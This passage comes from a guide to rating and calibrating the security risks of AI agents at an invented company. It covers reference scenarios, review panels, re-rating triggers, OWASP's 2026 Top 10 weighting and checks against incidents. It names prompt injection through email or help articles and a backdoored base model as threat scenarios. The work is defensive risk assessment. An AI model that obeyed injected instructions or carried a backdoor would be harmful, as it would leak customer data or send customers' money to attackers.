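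Suppose the real chance of the poisoned knowledge base scenario is 5%, and a model's estimates average 25% because it assumes that every employee can edit the articles. Its answers also vary randomly, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the team averages n independent answers, the typical (root-mean-square) error is

$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}}$$

Here b is the constant error of 20 points, and σ is the random variation of 10 points. One answer has a typical error of about 22.4 points. Averaging 100 answers reduces this only to about 20.0, because every answer contains the same mistake about permissions. The team's estimate would be very stable but five times too high.

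A second model may not help if it makes the same assumption. A more capable model would not help either if it had only the same sheet to read, because "only staff can edit the help articles" is ambiguous to any reader. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and newer models may well reason better about threats, but someone would still have to give them the permissions page or let them look the permissions up.

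A team that wants to use a model's ratings can test the model as it tests people, by having it rate scenarios with agreed answers that it hasn't seen. The team should present each scenario several times and in different words, then check how much the ratings vary and whether they are consistently too high or too low. The invented team also asks a model for missing scenarios before closing the list, since rejecting a bad suggestion at that stage takes only a minute.

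The facilitator shows the model's ratings only after people have revealed their own, so that nobody anchors on them. The team treats the model's reasons as points to check and leaves its ratings out of the median. For example, if the model rates the knowledge base 5 because "all employees have access", somebody checks that claim against the permissions page.

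## Keeping ratings comparable across systems and over time

So far, the invented company has rated both agents in one workshop. Suppose next year the head of customer support and the head of engineering each hold a workshop for their own agent. They use the same criteria sheet, but somebody has shortened the impact scale to fit on a slide, and level 5 now reads "severe harm to the service".

The support team's worst scenario is the poisoned knowledge base. The team rates its impact 5 because little could harm a support desk more than sending customers' money to a thief. They rate its likelihood 3 because they all remember a criminal stealing an employee's password in the spring. The engineering team gives the stolen signing keys the same ratings. Both scenarios are now Critical, so the company has two days to restrict or stop both agents.

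The original impact scale counts dollars and people for the whole company. On that scale, a loss of $120,000 spread over 300 customers is a 4, which lowers the knowledge base scenario to High. The likelihood is also too high, because the stolen password belonged to a salesperson who can't edit the help articles. Lowering it to 2 makes the scenario Medium, while the signing keys stay Critical.

The engineering team makes a different mistake with scenario 6, entry into an outside system. The team counts a block on outside connections that the company won't install until next quarter, and so lowers the likelihood from 3 to 2 and the priority from High to Medium. Anyone comparing the two teams' lists would overestimate the danger from the support agent and underestimate the danger from the coding agent.

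On a company-wide scale, an agent that books meeting rooms might never get a rating above Low. Some owners will object that this makes their systems look unimportant, but the board needs to see those low ratings when it divides the budget. The agent's owner can still number the scenarios in the order the team should fix them, without rating the first one Critical.

### Choosing and maintaining reference scenarios

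The original team practised on two reference scenarios, but comparing ratings between teams requires at least one scenario for every level of each scale. The company already has six suitable events from testing its priority table, and one more covers the lowest likelihood level.

| Level | Reference for impact | Reference for likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thieves take an encrypted laptop worth $900 | An earthquake destroys the office, about once in 500 years |
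| 2 | Staff pay a fake invoice for $8,000 | A fire breaks out in the server room (3% a year) |
| 3 | The website fails on a busy day, costing $60,000 | A departing employee takes customers' details |
| 4 | A departing employee takes 3,000 customers' details | The website fails on a busy day (70% a year) |
| 5 | Criminals encrypt every server and demand a ransom | Thieves take a laptop |

Someone who can't decide whether a new scenario's impact is 3 or 4 can ask whether it is closer to the failed website or the stolen customer details.

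A good reference example has well-known facts and is not close to the boundary between two levels. A loss of $240,000 would be a poor example of level 3, because a slightly higher estimate would make it a 4. Each level should also have examples of different kinds of harm, or people will struggle to compare a loss of privacy with a website failure. The leaked customer record would be a useful second example for impact level 3, but a poor one for likelihood, because the team's range for it runs from 3 to 5.

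The description of a reference scenario, including its controls, has to stay fixed. If the company starts phoning suppliers to confirm every invoice, fake invoices will become less likely to succeed. The reference still describes the company without those calls, so its likelihood stays at 4. If the team lowered it, they would be comparing new scenarios with a different standard from the one they used for earlier scenarios.

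References become less useful as staff leave and nobody remembers the day the website failed. The company should replace one or two at a time, so that it can still use the rest to compare old ratings with new ones. It should also keep a few out of regular use, because people can't test their judgement against agreed ratings they have memorised.

### A one-page profile of each system

Reference scenarios don't reveal that two teams have assumed different controls. For that, each team fills in the same short profile before its workshop.

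| | Support agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 240,000 emails a year | 10,000 tasks a year |
| Inputs | Email from anyone; help articles | Packages, web pages and a base model made by outsiders |
| Data | Every customer's record | Source code and signing keys |
| Tools | Looks up records, sends email, pays refunds | Runs code, installs packages, changes the repository |
| Autonomy | Staff approve refunds above the cap | Staff review its code, but not the packages it installs |
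| Logging | Staff read a sample of replies; an alert flags surges in refunds | Network logs; an alert flags logins to unapproved systems |
| Controls running today | Refund cap; filter for card numbers | No block on outside connections |

The profile also gives the model's version and the date. Planned controls go on a separate page so that nobody mistakes them for working ones. In the example above, the last row would have corrected the engineering team's rating for scenario 6.

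Profiles help people judge whether a difference in ratings is reasonable. Suppose the support team rates the likelihood of malicious instructions in email at 4, and the engineering team rates the likelihood of malicious instructions on web pages at 2. The profiles could explain the gap, since anyone can email the support agent, while an attacker has to wait for the coding agent to visit the right page. If two agents had nearly identical profiles, a gap of two levels would need another explanation.

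### Reviewers and blind panels

The easiest way to keep ratings comparable across several workshops is to have one person attend them all. This reviewer can point out that another team rated a similar leak lower and ask what is different. The reviewer should speak only after the participants have revealed their ratings. But a reviewer who misunderstands the scale will spread the same mistake to every workshop, so two people should share the job.

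A panel that re-rates some scenarios provides a more independent check. Suppose the company now has ten agents. Three people from different departments receive eight scenarios from each workshop, including some Low ones so that the panel can catch serious scenarios that a team rated too low. They see the facts, the assumed controls and the system profile, but not the original ratings or priorities. They will probably still recognise which agent they are rating, since only one pays refunds.

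The panel will disagree with some ratings even if every team has understood the scale. After all, 68% of participants in the CVSS follow-up changed at least one of their own severity ratings. The direction of the differences is more informative than their number. Say the panel disagrees with the engineering team on six of the eight impact ratings, with three higher and three lower. That looks like ordinary variation. If it also disagrees with the support team on six, and the support team's rating is higher every time, chance is a less likely explanation. Six differences would all point the same way by luck only about 3% of the time:

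$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^6 = \tfrac{1}{32} \approx 0.03$$

However, across ten workshops with six differences each, there is about a 27% chance that at least one workshop would show this pattern by luck. The company should therefore ask for the reasons behind the support team's ratings rather than simply lower them all by a level. The support team may, for example, have counted customers who were merely annoyed as people who "lose money or privacy", in which case it only needs to rate those scenarios again.

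The panel can also be wrong, because it knows less about each system than the people who run it. If a team can point to a fact missing from the scenario's description, it should add it there and keep its rating.

### Different teams should have different distributions

The company can also count how many scenarios each team puts at each priority. If one team rates 12 of 20 scenarios High or Critical and another rates 4 of 20, somebody should compare the two teams' profiles and ask the panel to look at more of their scenarios.

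It would be a mistake to require the same distribution of ratings from every team, even to stop teams claiming more than a fair share of the urgent work. In the original workshop, the support agent had one High and two Medium scenarios, and the coding agent had one Critical and two High. If each agent had to have exactly one Critical, one High and one Medium, the leaked customer record would become Critical, and the company would have two days to restrict or stop its support agent over a single customer's address. Either the backdoored model or the entry into an outside system would fall to Medium, and the head of engineering could then accept the risk without telling the managing director.

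Quotas are also easy to manipulate. If a team may call only 10% of its scenarios Critical and has two Critical scenarios on a list of ten, it can add ten trivial scenarios and keep both ratings.

If the budget is limited, the company can set an order of work across all the teams and leave the ratings as they are.

### Events that require a new rating

A rating covers twelve months, but the system may change sooner. The invented company rates the affected scenarios again after any of these events.

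| Event | Example | What to rate again |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The support agent moves to a newer model | Likelihood of the leaked record and the undue refunds |
| New tool or permission | The support agent can now change delivery addresses | Impact and likelihood of every scenario that could use the tool, plus any new scenarios |
| New data source | The coding agent starts reading bug reports that anyone can submit | Likelihood of every scenario that starts with outside text |
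| Public incident | Attackers use a new method to steal another company's signing keys | Likelihood of the stolen signing keys |
| Failed control | A test shows that the refund cap doesn't apply to gift vouchers | Every scenario that assumes the cap |

An engineer who requests a new permission should have to list the scenarios it affects. Otherwise the security team may not hear about the change until the next workshop.

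A better model can justify a lower rating, but this may take more evidence than people expect. The original rating for the leaked record came from 200 test emails, of which four succeeded. If all 200 fail against the new model, a true success rate of up to about 1.5% is still plausible. With 50 malicious emails a year, that rate would mean a 53% chance of at least one leak, so the old likelihood of 4 remains possible. If 1,000 test emails failed, the plausible maximum would be about 0.3% per email, or a 14% chance of at least one leak per year. That would rule out a 4, provided the test emails resembled real attacks.

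Public incidents can have too much influence on ratings because people remember dramatic stories. Every few months, a team could go through a list of recent attacks, such as OWASP's round-up of exploits against AI systems for the first quarter of 2026, and check whether any used a route that its ratings didn't consider. Another malicious package would change little, since the team already assumes a 30% chance that the coding agent installs one, but a package that can reach keys on a separate computer would be a reason to rate again.

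### When the criteria sheet changes

If the company doubles in size and raises the lower limit for an impact of 4 from $250,000 to $500,000, the rating for a $300,000 loss falls from 4 to 3. A chart of High and Critical scenarios would then show an improvement even though no risk had been reduced.

To avoid this, the company records the version of the sheet beside every rating and keeps the old ratings when it adds new ones. It also rates last year's scenarios with the new sheet, using last year's facts. Suppose 12 scenarios were rated High or Critical last year under the old sheet, and eight are this year under the new one. If only nine of last year's scenarios reach those levels under the new sheet, the change of sheet accounts for three of the drop of four, and the company has reduced the number by only one.

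If the wording of an anchor has changed, the same people should rate scenarios with both versions in one session. Otherwise, the ratings might differ because of a change of raters or a drift in one person's judgement instead of the new wording. A company with hundreds of scenarios can compare the versions on the reference scenarios and a sample of the others, then re-rate every open scenario that the change could affect.

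### The 2026 OWASP Top 10: votes and incidents

A company also needs to compare its ratings with what actually happens. OWASP recently tried this on a large scale with its Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of the most serious security risks in software that uses language models. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' votes.

OWASP (2026) says in its announcement of the 2026 edition that the research draws on "thousands of real-world AI security incidents" but doesn't say how much weight they carried. The weights come from press and vendor accounts. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), votes carried 75% of the weight and data from 6,639 incidents carried 25%. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's blog post, gives the same figures. ReversingLabs, another vendor, reports that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases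 and a database of AI harms, then built classifiers, programs that read the records and sorted those with enough detail.

| Risk | Practitioners' votes | Incident record | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | First | Outside the top ten | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | High | Agrees with the votes | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency (an AI system has too much power to act) | High | Agrees with the votes | 6 | 3 |
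| Misinformation (people or programs rely on false output) | Near the bottom | Near the top | 9 | 7 |

OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect", in which companies work hard to block these attacks, so fewer successful ones reach the databases. Invicti goes further and says that low counts mean the defences are working. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if practitioners had exaggerated the risk. Incident data alone can't show which explanation is right, but tests on undefended systems can. Researchers have measured high success rates against some of these systems, which supports OWASP's view.

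The incident record misses attacks that nobody notices or discloses, and it has other gaps. About 14% of the collected incidents lacked enough detail to classify. Vulnerability databases mainly cover flaws in widely used products, so they would probably miss a bad permission setting in one company's agent. A leak caused by prompt injection might be recorded as sensitive information disclosure if the report describes only the result.

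OWASP's project leads gave the votes more weight because they didn't want "one noisy year of data" to overturn practitioners' judgement. This is a reasonable precaution, and a fixed weight is easy to explain, but it gives the incident record the same influence on well-documented risks as on risks that rarely leave evidence. The invented company has a year of accounts for undue refunds and no useful records of backdoored models, so it should rate undue refunds mostly from the accounts and backdoored models mostly by judgement.

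Changes in rank between the two editions don't measure changes in risk, because OWASP also changed its method and several definitions. Improper output handling, in which software passes on a model's output without checking it, fell from fifth to tenth even though its definition became broader. Advait Patel, a security engineer, told ReversingLabs that it fell because the risks above it had become more urgent, not because output handling had become safer.

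The list also has a limited scope. Help Net Security quotes the project leads as saying that a risk belongs on OWASP's separate list for agents once the model has tools and memory and its actions have consequences. The invented company therefore shouldn't copy this ranking for its two agents.

### Comparing last year's ratings with what happened

A company can make the same comparison with its own records. Suppose the ten agents have 60 scenarios in total. At the end of the year, the company counts how many of the scenarios rated at each likelihood level happened. The expected numbers below use a typical chance for each level.

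| Likelihood level | Typical chance | Scenarios | Expected to happen | Happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 12 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5% | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 30% | 16 | 4.8 | 13 |
| 4 | 70% | 8 | 5.6 | 5 |
| 5 | 95% | 4 | 3.8 | 4 |

The ratings at level 3 were probably too low. Even if every scenario had a 50% chance, the most that level 3 allows, 13 or more of the 16 would happen only about 1% of the time. This assumes that the scenarios are independent, so the company should first check whether a single stolen account caused several of them.

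The result for level 1 is weak evidence, even though none of the 12 scenarios happened. If their average chance had been 22% instead of under 1%, there would still have been a 5% chance of that result. A single scenario is even harder to test. The team gave the poisoned knowledge base a chance of 4.5%. If the true chance were 20%, four years out of five would still pass without an attack, and the team would need 14 such years in a row to rule out 20% at the usual 5% standard.

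The company's own fixes also affect the comparison. If it changes the support agent in March so that the agent can send a record only to the address stored in that record, a year without leaks doesn't mean the original likelihood of 4 was wrong. The count should include only the months when the controls assumed in the rating were in place. It should also leave out scenarios like the backdoored model, which could have happened without anyone noticing.

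For rare scenarios, checking the estimates behind the rating is more useful. The team expected about 50 malicious emails a year. If this year's logs contain 140, the estimate was far too low, even if none caused a leak. At the measured success rate of 2%, 140 independent attempts would have a 94% chance of causing at least one leak, so the likelihood rating should rise from 4 to 5 if the old controls are still in place.
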